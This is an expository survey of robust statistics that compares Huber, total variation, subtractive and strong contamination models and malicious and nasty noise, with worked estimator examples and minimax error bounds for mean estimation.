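Suppose ε = 1/n, so a sample contains one outlier on average. All n points are clean with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, unless n is very small. At least one outlier therefore appears with probability about 63%. If the outlier distribution E always produces the value μ + nΔ, each outlier shifts the sample mean by about Δ, and the adversary can make Δ as large as it likes. So the mean fails even though the adversary cannot guarantee that the sample contains an outlier.

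With a larger ε, the sample is very likely to contain outliers. For 1,000 points and ε = 1%, the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 23,000. Collecting more data does not fix the sample mean, because an error of ε(m − μ) remains, where m is the mean of the outlier distribution E and μ is the true mean.

The mean also loses precision when E is symmetric about μ, even though the outliers on the two sides cancel on average. The variance of a single observation is then (1 − ε)σ² + εs², where s² is the average squared distance of an outlier from μ and can be enormous. Even mild outliers reduce the mean's precision. In Tukey's example, 10% of the points come from a normal distribution three times as wide as D, and Hampel reports that the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%. The best estimator for this mixture would therefore need only about 70 observations to match the mean's precision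 with 100. The median does better than the mean for this mixture, and a 6% trimmed mean keeps an efficiency above 95%.

All this assumes that values can be arbitrarily large. But in an election poll where some respondents hide their true opinion, each answer is one of k candidates, and the analyst wants to estimate each candidate's true share. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that no estimator of these shares improves on the sample proportions by more than a constant factor, even if the analyst knows ε.

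### Huber's estimator

Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of an approximately valid statistical model. In Huber's main problem, D is normal with a known variance, here 1, and E is symmetric about μ. Huber looked for the estimator that minimizes the largest possible variance in large samples over all such E.

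Huber searched among estimators that choose T to minimise a sum ρ(x₁ − T) + … + ρ(xₙ − T), where the function ρ sets the penalty for each residual, the distance from a data point to the estimate. Squaring the residuals gives the mean, and taking their absolute values gives the median. Huber's penalty is a mixture of the two:

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k.

The slope of this penalty, ψ(t), is the pull that a point with residual t exerts on the estimate. It equals t for small residuals and is capped at k or −k for large ones. The estimate is the value of T at which the pulls sum to zero.

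The five values −1.2, −0.3, 0.1, 1.0 and 100 have mean 19.92 and median 0.1. Huber's estimate with k = 1.5 is 0.275. The first four residuals from it are −1.475, −0.575, −0.175 and 0.725, which sum to −1.5, and the fifth is capped at 1.5, so the total is zero. Replacing 100 with a million does not change this estimate. The estimate is also the ordinary mean of the data after replacing 100 with 1.775, which is k above the estimate.

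The best cap depends on ε. In large samples, n times the variance of such an estimator approaches

E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

where E[·] here means the average over the contaminated distribution, with residuals measured from μ. The numerator is the typical squared pull. The slope ψ′ is 1 within k of the centre and 0 beyond, so the denominator is the squared share of points close enough to hold the estimate in place. An outlier further out than k is the most harmful on both counts, because it adds the maximum, k², to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. How much further out it lies makes no difference. If A is the average of ψ² for clean data and B is the probability that a clean point lies within k of the centre, the worst case is

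((1 − ε)A + εk²) / ((1 − ε)B)².

A high cap lets outliers pull too hard, while a low one wastes information from good points. According to *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), the best compromise solves

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−k) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below −k. The solution is about 1.95 for ε = 1%, 1.40 for 5% and 1.14 for 10%.

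The adversary's best reply is a distribution with a normal centre and exponential tails. Within k of μ, the observed density is exactly (1 − ε) times the normal one, the lowest that the density condition allows, so E has no outliers there. Further out, the density falls like e^(−k|x − μ|), more slowly than the normal density. The adversary gains nothing from heavier tails, because the cap makes remote outliers no more harmful than moderate ones. For this distribution, Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator, the value of μ that makes the observed data most probable, and no other estimator of the same general type has a smaller variance. Neither side can improve by changing its choice alone, which makes the estimator "minimax".

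### Variance, bias and the symmetry assumption

If the outlier distribution E is symmetric about μ, the estimate converges to μ, and only variance is left to compare. If the outliers fall mostly on one side of μ, the estimate has a bias that does not shrink as n grows.

An adversary has no reason to choose a symmetric E, and many accidents, such as the clerk's misplaced decimal point, are one-sided too. Huber needed symmetry because without it the same contaminated distribution can arise from clean distributions with different centres, so the centre is not uniquely determined.

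Huber's paper also contains a separate result about bias that allows any E. As Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) explain in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, the median has the smallest maximum bias of all translation-equivariant estimators. The worst E for the median puts every outlier on the same side of it. If they all lie above it, the median is μ + b, where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. For ε = 5%, b is 0.066.

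In the paper, one estimator is thus best for variance and another is best for bias. The formulas above give the following values for normal data with σ = 1 and ε = 5%.

| Estimator | n × variance, clean data | Largest n × variance, symmetric E | Largest bias, any E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.088 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 | 0.066 |

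Huber's estimator is a good compromise in small samples. It raises the variance by only 5% when the data are clean, and its extra bias is small compared with the ordinary sampling error. In larger samples the bias dominates. If all the outliers lie far out on one side, the median has the smaller mean squared error once n exceeds roughly 150.

Fraiman and colleagues simulated the coverage of confidence intervals that ignore bias. They drew 10,000 normal samples of each size, placed the outliers at 4, and computed 95% intervals from Huber's estimator with a cap of 1.345. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time for n = 20, but only 39% of the time for n = 200. With 20% contamination and n = 200, they almost never did. Coverage fell with more data because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. At 10% contamination the bias is about 0.18, which is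 much less than the interval's half-width of 0.52 at n = 20 but slightly more than its half-width of 0.175 at n = 200.

Later work removed the symmetry assumption. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, allowed asymmetric contamination and judged estimators by mean squared error, using a model in which the bias shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Fraiman and colleagues kept ε fixed and looked for the shortest confidence intervals that remain valid for every E. The optimal estimator is almost indistinguishable from Huber's, except that its cap, k, depends on the sample size. For 95% intervals and ε = 5%, the best cap falls from 1.16 at n = 20 to 0.55 at n = 500, so the analyst should move towards the median as the sample grows.

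### A fixed number of outliers

A close variant of Huber's model fixes the number of outliers. Before the sample exists, the adversary chooses εn positions in the dataset and the values to put there, and fresh draws from D fill the other positions. Canonne and colleagues call this the oblivious contamination model. Choosing positions in advance gives the adversary no advantage over picking them at random, because the clean draws are independent and identically distributed. The good points that the outliers replace are therefore a random selection, as in Huber's model.

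In Huber's model, the outliers are independent draws from E, so their average varies by chance. An adversary who chooses all 50 forged values in advance can coordinate them, for example by making their average exactly 3 or by spacing them evenly. To separate the effect of coordination from that of fixing the number of outliers, Bateni and Dalalyan define an intermediate model in which the number is fixed but the outliers are still independent draws from one distribution.

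Coordination among outliers makes little difference when estimating a normal mean, since even much stronger adversaries barely increase the achievable error. It may matter for the easier task of testing whether the mean is zero or at least some distance from zero. Canonne and colleagues conjecture that in high dimensions, this test needs more samples when the outliers are coordinated than when they are independent. They prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed under Huber's model, but leave open whether any test can reach it.

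## Total variation closeness: removing points as well as adding them

Huber contamination replaces genuine points with outliers only at random. Real datasets lose points more selectively. Dissatisfied customers may not return a questionnaire, a meter may record nothing above the top of its scale, and a researcher may drop runs that look wrong. Modeling these losses requires letting the adversary choose which genuine points to remove.

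### Removing points

Under subtractive contamination, an adversary can only remove points. The analyst receives independent draws from D conditioned on an event of probability at least 1 − ε, and never sees points for which the event fails. The event may depend on chance as well as on a point's value, so the adversary can discard every value above some cutoff, or a random half of the values above a lower cutoff.

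If p is the density of D and p′ the density of the observed data, the model amounts to the inequality

p′(x) ≤ p(x)/(1 − ε) for every x.

Vallinayagam and colleagues prove the equivalence with a short argument. Suppose the adversary keeps a point of value x with probability a(x), and keeps a share K of all points. Then p′(x) = a(x)p(x)/K, which is at most p(x)/(1 − ε) because a(x) ≤ 1 and K ≥ 1 − ε. Conversely, for any p′ that satisfies the inequality, the adversary can keep x with probability (1 − ε)p′(x)/p(x), and the surviving points then have density p′. (Their own convention differs slightly. They require the event to have probability at least 1/(1 + ε), which for ε = 10% is 0.909 instead of 0.9.)

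Huber's density condition, p′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)p(x), limits how far the density can fall at any point, while the condition for removal limits how far it can rise. Swapping D and the observed distribution turns each inequality into the other, just as taking forged questionnaires out of a pile reverses adding them.

### Replacing points

General contamination combines the two powers. The observed data are independent draws from

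X = D − εL + εE,

where L is the distribution of the points that the adversary takes out and E is the distribution of the points that go in. Nobody can remove what is not there, so εL must not exceed D anywhere.

We can picture total variation contamination as an adversary who handles the questionnaires one at a time, following a rule fixed in advance. For each possible answer, the rule gives the chance of replacing it and what to put in its place, and the overall chance of a replacement is at most ε. The adversary can target the highest incomes or the angriest complaints, whereas in Huber's model every answer must have the same chance of being replaced. But the adversary can't compare one questionnaire with the others, as one who reads the whole sample first could.

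If an analyst could identify and delete every outlier under total variation contamination, the remaining points would be draws from (D − εL)/(1 − ε), a version of D with selected points missing. Under Huber contamination, the same deletion would leave a clean sample.

### Three definitions of one distance

General contamination has a simpler description in terms of total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q with densities p and q, this distance, here δ, has three equivalent definitions:

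- half the total difference between the densities, ½∫|p(x) − q(x)|dx;
- the largest gap |P(S) − Q(S)| between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event S;
- the smallest possible chance that Y and Z disagree, when we draw them as a pair in which Y has distribution P and Z has distribution Q.

A coupling of P and Q is a way of drawing Y and Z together so that Y has distribution P and Z has distribution Q. The two draws can be independent, in which case they usually differ, or the coupling can make them equal as often as P and Q allow.

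Take a survey question with three possible answers.

| | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean distribution D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Observed distribution X | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The differences are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.10, and half their sum is 0.10. The event with the largest gap is "unsure", at 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The bottom row, which adds up to 0.90, gives a coupling of the two distributions. With probability 0.90, Y and Z share one answer drawn in proportion to that row. Otherwise, Z is "unsure" and Y comes from what D has left over, which is "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Y and Z therefore disagree with probability 0.10. No coupling can make them disagree less often, because Z is "unsure" 30% of the time and Y only 20%.

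The general proof follows the same steps, and University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) gives it and writes out the coupling. The overlap of the two densities, the integral of min(p, q), is 1 − δ. Since both densities integrate to 1, the surplus of p over q and the surplus of q over p each have mass δ. Adding the two surpluses and halving gives the first definition. The two distributions' probabilities for S, the event on which p exceeds q, differ by δ, and no other event has a larger gap. Drawing a common value from the overlap whenever possible makes Y and Z disagree with probability δ. They must disagree at least that often under every coupling, because the probability that Y falls in S is δ higher than the probability that Z does.

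It follows that general contamination is the same as total variation contamination, meaning that it produces exactly the distributions within total variation distance ε of D. Any distribution X it produces satisfies X − D = ε(E − L), so no event changes its probability by more than ε. Conversely, if X is at distance δ ≤ ε from D, the adversary can produce it by removing the surplus of D over X and inserting the surplus of X over D. If δ is smaller than ε, the adversary uses up the rest of the allowance by replacing some points with identical ones. In the survey, the removed answers L are 80% "yes" and 20% "no", and the inserted answers E are all "unsure".

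### What one power cannot imitate

Both weaker models fit inside this ball of radius ε around D. Huber contamination is the case L = D, in which the removed points are a random selection. For subtractive contamination, if X is the distribution that remains after εL is removed from D, then D = (1 − ε)X + εL, which rearranges to X = D − εL + εX. The adversary in effect replaces the removed points with fresh draws from X.

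The ball also contains distributions that neither weaker model can reach at the same ε. Replacing 10% of the answers was enough to produce the survey distribution above. An adversary who can only add answers needs ε = 16%, because "yes" has to fall from 0.50 to 0.42, which is 84% of its original share. An adversary who can only remove answers must discard a third of them, because "unsure" has to rise to one and a half times its original share.

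Two distributions can be close in total variation even when adding points cannot turn one into the other. Let D be a normal distribution, and let X be the same distribution with its top 1% deleted and the rest scaled up to compensate. The total variation distance between them is exactly 0.01. But X has zero density beyond about 2.33σ above the mean, where D has positive density, so X violates Huber's density condition for every ε below 1. Adding points to D can shrink the tail's share of the data but cannot remove the tail. Removing points cannot put 1% of the data at a single value, as adding can, because a normal distribution gives each single value probability zero.

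Vallinayagam and colleagues show that rescaling ε does not fix this in general. Apart from the two inclusions above, no model's set of distributions contains another's for every D, whatever constant multiplies ε. Distributions with only two outcomes are enough to prove this. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability ε, an adversary who can replace an ε fraction of the tosses can eliminate heads, but one who can only add tosses cannot.

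We now know which distributions each adversary can produce exactly, but not how much harm it can do. For instance, deleting the top 1% of a normal distribution lowers its median by only 0.013σ. To compare the harm, we need to know which clean distributions the analyst could confuse with one another.

### When two distributions become indistinguishable

Suppose the clean distribution is either P or Q, which are at total variation distance δ from each other. If the adversary can turn both of them into the same distribution Z, then it is impossible to tell from samples of Z, however many, which was the original. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* constructs Z for each kind of adversary.

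| The adversary may | Density of Z | Possible whenever |
|---|---|---|
| Add points | max(p, q)/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε) |
| Remove points | min(p, q)/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ ε |
| Do both | (p + q)/2 | δ ≤ 2ε |

Write W for the overlap of P and Q, scaled up to total probability 1, and A and B for their surpluses, scaled up in the same way. Then

P = (1 − δ)W + δA and Q = (1 − δ)W + δB.

An adversary who can remove points can delete δA from P or δB from Q, leaving W in both cases. Either deletion requires an allowance of δ.

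An adversary who can only add points can add B to P or A to Q, but cannot delete A from P. Either addition produces the same pile, (1 − δ)W + δA + δB, with total mass 1 + δ. The added points make up a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of this pile, which is at most ε exactly when δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

If P and Q are at total variation distance δ, their average is at distance δ/2 from each. An adversary who can both add and remove points, and so move a distribution by up to ε, can therefore turn either one into that average whenever δ ≤ 2ε, which makes P and Q indistinguishable.

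Suppose ε = 10% and an analyst sees a coin land heads in exactly half of its tosses, however many there are. If the adversary can only add tosses, the true probability of heads could be anywhere from 0.444 to 0.556. If the adversary can only remove tosses, the range is 0.45 to 0.55, and if it can do both, the range is 0.40 to 0.60.

Suppose the means of P and Q are a distance g apart. No estimate can be closer than g/2 to both means. When the data come from Z, the estimator's output has the same distribution whether P or Q was the clean distribution, so for at least one of them it errs by g/2 or more with probability at least one half. This limit holds for every estimator, however slow to compute, and for every sample size.

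The thresholds are also exact, because an analyst can tell P from Q as soon as δ exceeds them. Let S be the event where p exceeds q. If the adversary can replace a fraction ε of the data, the share that falls in S is at least P(S) − ε when the clean distribution is P, and at most Q(S) + ε when it is Q, apart from sampling error. Since P(S) − Q(S) = δ, the two ranges do not overlap once δ > 2ε. Similar arithmetic gives the other two thresholds.

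Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, analysed a test of this kind, which chooses P or Q according to which of P(S) and Q(S) is closer to the observed share. Under Huber contamination, the worst-case probabilities of its two kinds of error add up to at most

4 exp(−n(δ − 2ε)²/2).

With δ = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 points, that is under 3%. The test can be run without knowing ε, and a single wild value can change the observed share by at most 1/n. The classical likelihood ratio test multiplies one factor per data point, so one wild value can outweigh all the others.

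Chen and colleagues then turn the test into an estimator. They cover the family with a finite grid of candidate distributions, run the test on every pair, and choose the candidate that wins most often. Its total variation distance from D is at most of order ε, plus a term for sampling error. No estimator can do substantially better, by the argument with Z.

### Half the data, and no assumptions

Total variation distance never exceeds 1. The thresholds for adding points, ε/(1 − ε), and for replacing them, 2ε, both reach 1 at ε = 1/2. From that point on, the adversary can make any two distributions look the same, so both models require ε < 1/2. The threshold for removing points is ε, which reaches 1 only at ε = 1. Even after an adversary has removed 90% of the points from a normal distribution of known variance, the remaining data still confine its mean to a bounded range.

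In the other models too, some estimation is possible when ε exceeds one half, if the analyst accepts a weaker answer. Hopkins (2026), in the MIT lecture *Robust Statistics*, describes list-decodable estimation, in which the algorithm returns several candidate means and guarantees only that one of them is close to the truth. A list of order 1/(1 − ε) candidates suffices. The analyst can then pick out the right candidate using one trustworthy data point, even though that point is far too noisy to estimate the mean by itself.

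Indistinguishable pairs also show why we need some assumption about D. Let P be a standard normal distribution, and let Q be a mixture that is standard normal 99% of the time and equal to one million otherwise. Their total variation distance is 0.01, but their means are 0 and 10,000. If D could be either one, an analyst who allows for 1% contamination cannot tell which it is. Replacing one million with a larger number can make the error arbitrarily large. Closeness in total variation therefore does not limit the difference in means unless the analyst rules out such distributions.

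At the other extreme, if D always produces the same number, the majority value is the mean, so an adversary with less than half the data can do no harm. Useful assumptions about D lie between these two extremes.

### Exact limits for a normal mean

Let D be normal with variance 1 and unknown mean. Two such distributions with means g apart have densities that cross halfway between the means. The University of Washington notes use this to show that their distance is the probability that a standard normal value lies within g/2 of zero, which is

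δ = 2Φ(g/2) − 1.

Setting δ equal to each threshold and solving for g/2 gives the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee:

- Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) if the adversary can add points;
- Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/2) if the adversary can remove them;
- Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) if the adversary can do both.

The median attains all three limits when the sample is large. The worst attack on it pushes in one direction only. If the adversary deletes the lowest ε of the distribution and places the same amount far above the centre, the median moves up to the point b where the remaining probability below it is one half, so Φ(b) − ε = 1/2 and b = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). With addition alone the equation is (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, as before, and with removal alone it is (Φ(b) − ε)/(1 − ε) = 1/2. Solving these equations gives the limits just listed.

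| ε | Removing only | Adding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0125 | 0.0127 | 0.0251 |
| 10% | 0.126 | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 30% | 0.385 | 0.566 | 0.842 |
| 49% | 0.659 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

For small ε, an adversary who can both add and remove points can shift the median about twice as far as one who can do only one of these. Adding a fraction ε of points above the median, or removing a fraction ε from below it, moves the median past about ε/2 of the original distribution. The standard normal density is about 1/√(2π) near its centre, so the median shifts by about (ε/2)√(2π) = √(π/2)·ε, or 1.25ε. Replacing a fraction ε of points can move the median past twice as much of the distribution, so it can shift by at most about √(2π)·ε, or 2.51ε.

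The factor of two matters more in larger samples. At ε = 5%, corruption can shift the median by at most 0.066 if points are only added, and by at most 0.126 if they can also be removed. The median's ordinary sampling error is about 0.125 with 100 points but only 0.0125 with 10,000. In the larger sample, an analyst who wrongly assumes that points are only added will be far too confident in the estimate.

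An analyst may be able to detect corruption on this scale but not correct for it. At ε = 10%, the hardest case that an adversary can create by both adding and removing points is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −0.253 and 0.253. This mixture looks almost exactly like a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.03. An analyst who knows that the standard deviation should be 1 can, with a large enough sample, conclude that someone has tampered with the data. But the mixture is symmetric, so the analyst cannot tell whether the true mean is −0.253 or 0.253.

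Ando and Kimura (2002), in *A characterization of the neighborhoods defined by certain special capacities*, treat all three models at once, along with mixtures of them. They allow every distribution X for which

X(S) ≤ cD(S) + γ for every event S,

where c and γ are two constants. Setting c = 1 − ε and γ = ε gives Huber's model, c = 1 and γ = ε gives total variation, and c = 1/(1 − ε) and γ = 0 gives removal. If D is symmetric with a single peak, they prove, Huber's result that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median holds whatever the constants. For a normal distribution with variance 1, that bias is Φ⁻¹((2c + 2γ − 1)/(2c)).

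The general formula is useful because the amounts of loss and forgery are rarely equal. Suppose 20% of the people in a survey don't answer, for reasons that may depend on what they would have said, and 5% of the returned questionnaires are forged. Then c = 0.95/0.8 = 1.19 and γ = 0.05, and the median can be off by 0.31 standard deviations. The forgeries alone could move it by 0.066 and the missing answers alone by 0.253. Surveys often lose far more answers than anyone forges, and in that case removal causes most of the error, even though removing a point has less effect than adding one.

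Near ε = 1/2 the factor of two shrinks, as the bottom row of the table shows, because both limits are far out in the tail, where a small change in probability no longer corresponds to a small distance. The median's error still grows only slowly, and *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that no estimator can avoid this growth under Huber contamination. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) finds the same slow growth in any dimension, even against an adversary who sees the data before replacing any of it. It also finds that with k corrupted points out of n, the sampling error is of the order expected from n − 2k clean points, as if each corrupted point cancelled a clean one. For a million points with 49% contamination, n − 2k is 20,000.

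The three lower limits hold unchanged in d dimensions when the covariance is the identity, since two such distributions differ only along the line that joins their means. They are harder to attain, but *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) comes within a factor of about √2 of them for small ε when the adversary can only add points. Estimating the mean along one direction with error at most b confines μ to a slab of width 2b. The slabs for all directions intersect in a convex region of diameter at most 2b. In any dimension, such a region fits inside a ball of radius √2·b, and the centre of that ball is the estimate.

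### Other families of distributions

Exact normality is a strong assumption. For a broader family of distributions, the best error is, up to a constant factor, the largest difference in mean between two members whose total variation distance is about ε. That difference can be large only if the family contains distributions in which a small share of the probability contributes a lot to the mean.

If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, a simple pair of distributions gives the limit on accuracy. Let P always produce 0, and let Q produce 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The mean of Q is ε × 1/√ε = √ε, and its variance is 1 − ε. With ε = 1%, Q produces 10 one time in a hundred and has mean 0.1. Adding outliers turns P into Q, and removing the nonzero values turns Q into P, so the analyst cannot tell them apart under any of the three models. Any estimator must therefore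 have an error of at least √ε/2, half the gap between the means, on one of the two.

No pair in this family can do much better for the adversary. Hopkins proves this with a coupling. Let Y and Z have variance at most σ² and disagree with probability at most ε. Their difference is zero except when they disagree, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gap g between their means:

g² ≤ ε × E[(Y − Z)²] ≤ ε(4σ² + g²).

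Solving for g gives g ≤ 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is about 0.2σ for ε = 1%.

A limit on higher moments restricts the adversary further. If the average of |x − μ|ᵏ is at most 1, a share ε of the probability can lie no further than about ε^(−1/k) from the mean, so it can shift the mean by at most about ε^(1 − 1/k). This bound is √ε for k = 2, as before, and approaches ε as k grows.

Log-concave distributions, such as the normal, uniform and exponential, have densities whose logarithm is concave. Their tails fall at least exponentially fast. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the largest ε fraction of values lies above log(1/ε). This suggests an error of order ε log(1/ε), which *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives as the best possible rate. For example, deleting the longest 1% of exponential waiting times with mean 1 lowers the mean by 0.047.

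| What the analyst knows about D | Best error, up to a constant | Value at ε = 1%, ignoring the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1 | ε | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation 1, tails as thin as a normal's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Log-concave with standard deviation 1 | ε log(1/ε) | 0.05 |
| k-th central moment at most 1 | ε^(1 − 1/k) | 0.05 for k = 3 |
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.1 |
| Nothing | Unlimited | Unlimited |

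The first two rows differ by a factor of √log(1/ε), even though the tails are equally thin in both. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the extra factor is unavoidable even in one dimension, and truncated normal distributions show why. Suppose one distribution is a standard normal with the top 1.96% cut off, and another is a standard normal with the same amount cut off the bottom. They are at distance 0.02, so an adversary who can replace 1% of the data can make them indistinguishable. Their means are −0.049 and 0.049, so the analyst may be off by 0.049. If D must be exactly normal, the limit is 0.025, because the analyst knows that both tails should be there. When truncated distributions are also possible, a missing tail may be the adversary's work or a real feature of D.

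The trimmed mean attains the rates in every row of the table except the first and the last. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that if removing any 2ε′ share of D changes its mean by at most η, where ε′ is slightly larger than ε, then trimming an ε′ share from each end and averaging the rest gives an error of at most η. This holds given enough data, even if the adversary can remove points as well as add them. Some such condition is also necessary. If removing a 2ε share of D can move its mean by more than η, and the family contains the remaining distribution, then that distribution is within 2ε of D and an error of η/2 is unavoidable. An analyst can therefore judge how vulnerable a mean is to forged data by checking how much deleting genuine data could change it.

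In the bounded-variance family, the analyst needs to know either ε or σ to guarantee an error of order σ√ε. Suppose the data are 99% zeros and 1% tens. They may be clean, in which case ε is 0, σ is about 1 and the mean is 0.1. Or D may always produce 0, with 1% contamination, in which case σ and the mean are both 0. Since σ√ε is 0 in both cases, an estimator with this guarantee would have to return both means exactly from the same data, which is impossible even with unlimited data.

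In higher dimensions the √ε rate does not get worse. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) considers Huber contamination of a distribution with known covariance Σ and otherwise unknown shape. For ε below about 0.3%, the best squared error that an estimator can guarantee with probability 1 − τ is of order

tr(Σ)/n + ‖Σ‖ε + ‖Σ‖ log(1/τ)/n,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the coordinates and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. For the identity covariance, the sampling term is d/n and the contamination term is just ε, whether the data have one dimension or 10,000.

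## Strong contamination: an adversary who reads the sample first

Under total variation contamination, the adversary fixes a rule for replacing questionnaires before any come back, and the rule treats each one separately. In the strong contamination model, the adversary reads all the questionnaires first and can choose the forgeries based on which way the sample happens to lean.

### The procedure

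1. The algorithm asks for n points, and n independent draws from D make up the clean sample.
2. The adversary, who knows D and the algorithm, reads all n points.
3. The adversary removes up to εn of them and puts an arbitrary point in place of each.
4. The algorithm receives the resulting n points without knowing which ones the adversary changed.

Hopkins also gives the adversary unlimited computing power. Vallinayagam and colleagues shuffle the corrupted data before the algorithm sees them, so the algorithm can learn nothing from a point's position. Authors differ on whether to round εn up or down, but the choice hardly matters.

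Here ε is a fraction of the sample, not a probability. With n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the adversary can change at most 50 points. The unchanged points may not be a random selection, because the adversary may have replaced the 50 largest.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe the change as a swap in the order of two conditions. A guarantee against total variation contamination holds for every distribution within ε of D, with high probability over the sample drawn from that distribution. A guarantee against strong contamination holds with high probability over the clean sample, for every dataset that differs from that sample in at most εn points. The order matters because an algorithm may fail on a few samples, and which samples those are may depend on the corruption. An oblivious adversary chooses a corruption before the sample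 is drawn, so it succeeds only if the algorithm happens to fail on that sample. A strong adversary sees the sample first and can choose a corruption that makes the algorithm fail on it.

### Data that are no longer independent draws

Suppose the clean data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and ε = 5%. The number of heads has mean 500 and standard deviation about 16. A strong adversary can turn over up to 50 coins after seeing the sample, which is enough to make the number of heads exactly 500 in all but about one sample in 700. Independent tosses give exactly 500 heads at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the coin's bias. The corrupted data therefore cannot be independent draws from any one distribution.

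Blanc and Valiant use a more extreme example, with ε = 1/2. The adversary turns over every coin that shows the less common face, so the data are all heads or all tails, with equal probability. Each toss is still heads half the time, but any two tosses always agree. Independent tosses of a coin would always agree only if the coin always landed on the same face, and then every sample would show that face.

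The loss of independence breaks some standard methods. An analyst can make a learning algorithm more reliable by running it on several separate batches of data and using a reserved batch to pick the best result. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that this can fail when the adversary has read all the data, because the corruption in one batch can depend on the contents of the others. They needed a more delicate procedure to get the same benefit. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, though, algorithms only occasionally need the corrupted data to be independent, and most of the algorithms in that textbook work under strong contamination.

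### Only adding or only removing

Each one-sided model also has an adaptive version, in which the adversary reads the clean sample first.

An adaptive add-only adversary reads the clean points, then adds points of its choice without changing or removing any. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* starts with n clean points and lets the adversary add εn/(1 − ε), rounded up. For n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, that is 53 points. Vallinayagam and colleagues fix the final size at n, so the adversary reads 950 clean points and adds 50. Under both conventions, about 5% of the final dataset comes from the adversary.

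An adaptive remove-only adversary reads all n points and then deletes up to εn of them. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, it can delete exactly the 50 largest. An oblivious adversary who wants to censor the top 5% must set a cutoff before seeing the sample, so the number of points it deletes varies from sample to sample. Vallinayagam and colleagues have the adversary replace each deleted point with a blank, so the dataset keeps n entries and the analyst can see how many points are missing.

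A strong adversary can do anything an add-only or remove-only adversary can. It imitates the add-only adversary by discarding εn points at random, reading the remaining clean points, and then filling the vacant places. It imitates the remove-only adversary by overwriting its chosen points with blanks.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists developed similar models for labelled examples, such as an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". The algorithm has to learn the rule that assigns the labels.

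Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one a biased coin comes up heads with probability ε. On heads, the adversary supplies anything it likes, knowing the examples so far but not the later ones; otherwise the algorithm receives a genuine example. Because the coin determines which examples are replaced, the adversary cannot target particular genuine examples for removal. In a variant that Blanc, Huang and colleagues call strong malicious noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and all the coin tosses before choosing any replacements.

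In 2002 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, in which the adversary reads the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. This is the same as strong contamination except, in some definitions, for the budget. Blanc, Huang and colleagues make the number of replaced examples random, with the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of the ε-coin. Only the overall distribution is fixed, so the adversary may choose the number based on the sample, replacing many examples when the clean data are already skewed in the direction it wants and few when they aren't. Other authors, including Blanc and Valiant, use "nasty noise" for the version with a fixed limit of εn replacements.

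The models compare as follows.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What it puts in | Which genuine points are lost | Number of corrupted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | No data | Independent draws from E | A random selection | Random |
| Total variation contamination | No data, but its rule can respond to each point separately | Whatever the rule specifies | Those the rule selects | Random |
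| Malicious noise | Earlier points | Anything | A random selection | Random |
| Adaptive add-only | The whole clean sample | Anything | None | Fixed limit |
| Adaptive remove-only | The whole clean sample | Nothing | Its choice | Fixed limit |
| Strong contamination | The whole clean sample | Anything | Its choice | Fixed limit |
| Nasty noise, as defined in 2002 | The whole clean sample | Anything | Its choice | Random |

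Blanc and Valiant describe many of these models with a cost function ρ, where ρ(x, y) is the cost of changing a point x into y. Leaving a point alone has cost 0, and the average cost per point may not exceed 1. If every change has cost 1/ε, the adversary can change up to a fraction ε of the points. Applying the limit to the actual sample gives strong contamination, while applying it to the expected cost of a single draw gives total variation contamination. The two models thus share a cost function and differ only in when the adversary chooses the changes.

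Some noise models limit which changes the adversary can make. If it can only replace points with blanks, the model is removal. If it can change labels but not the examples, the model is agnostic noise for an oblivious adversary and "nasty classification noise" for an adaptive one.

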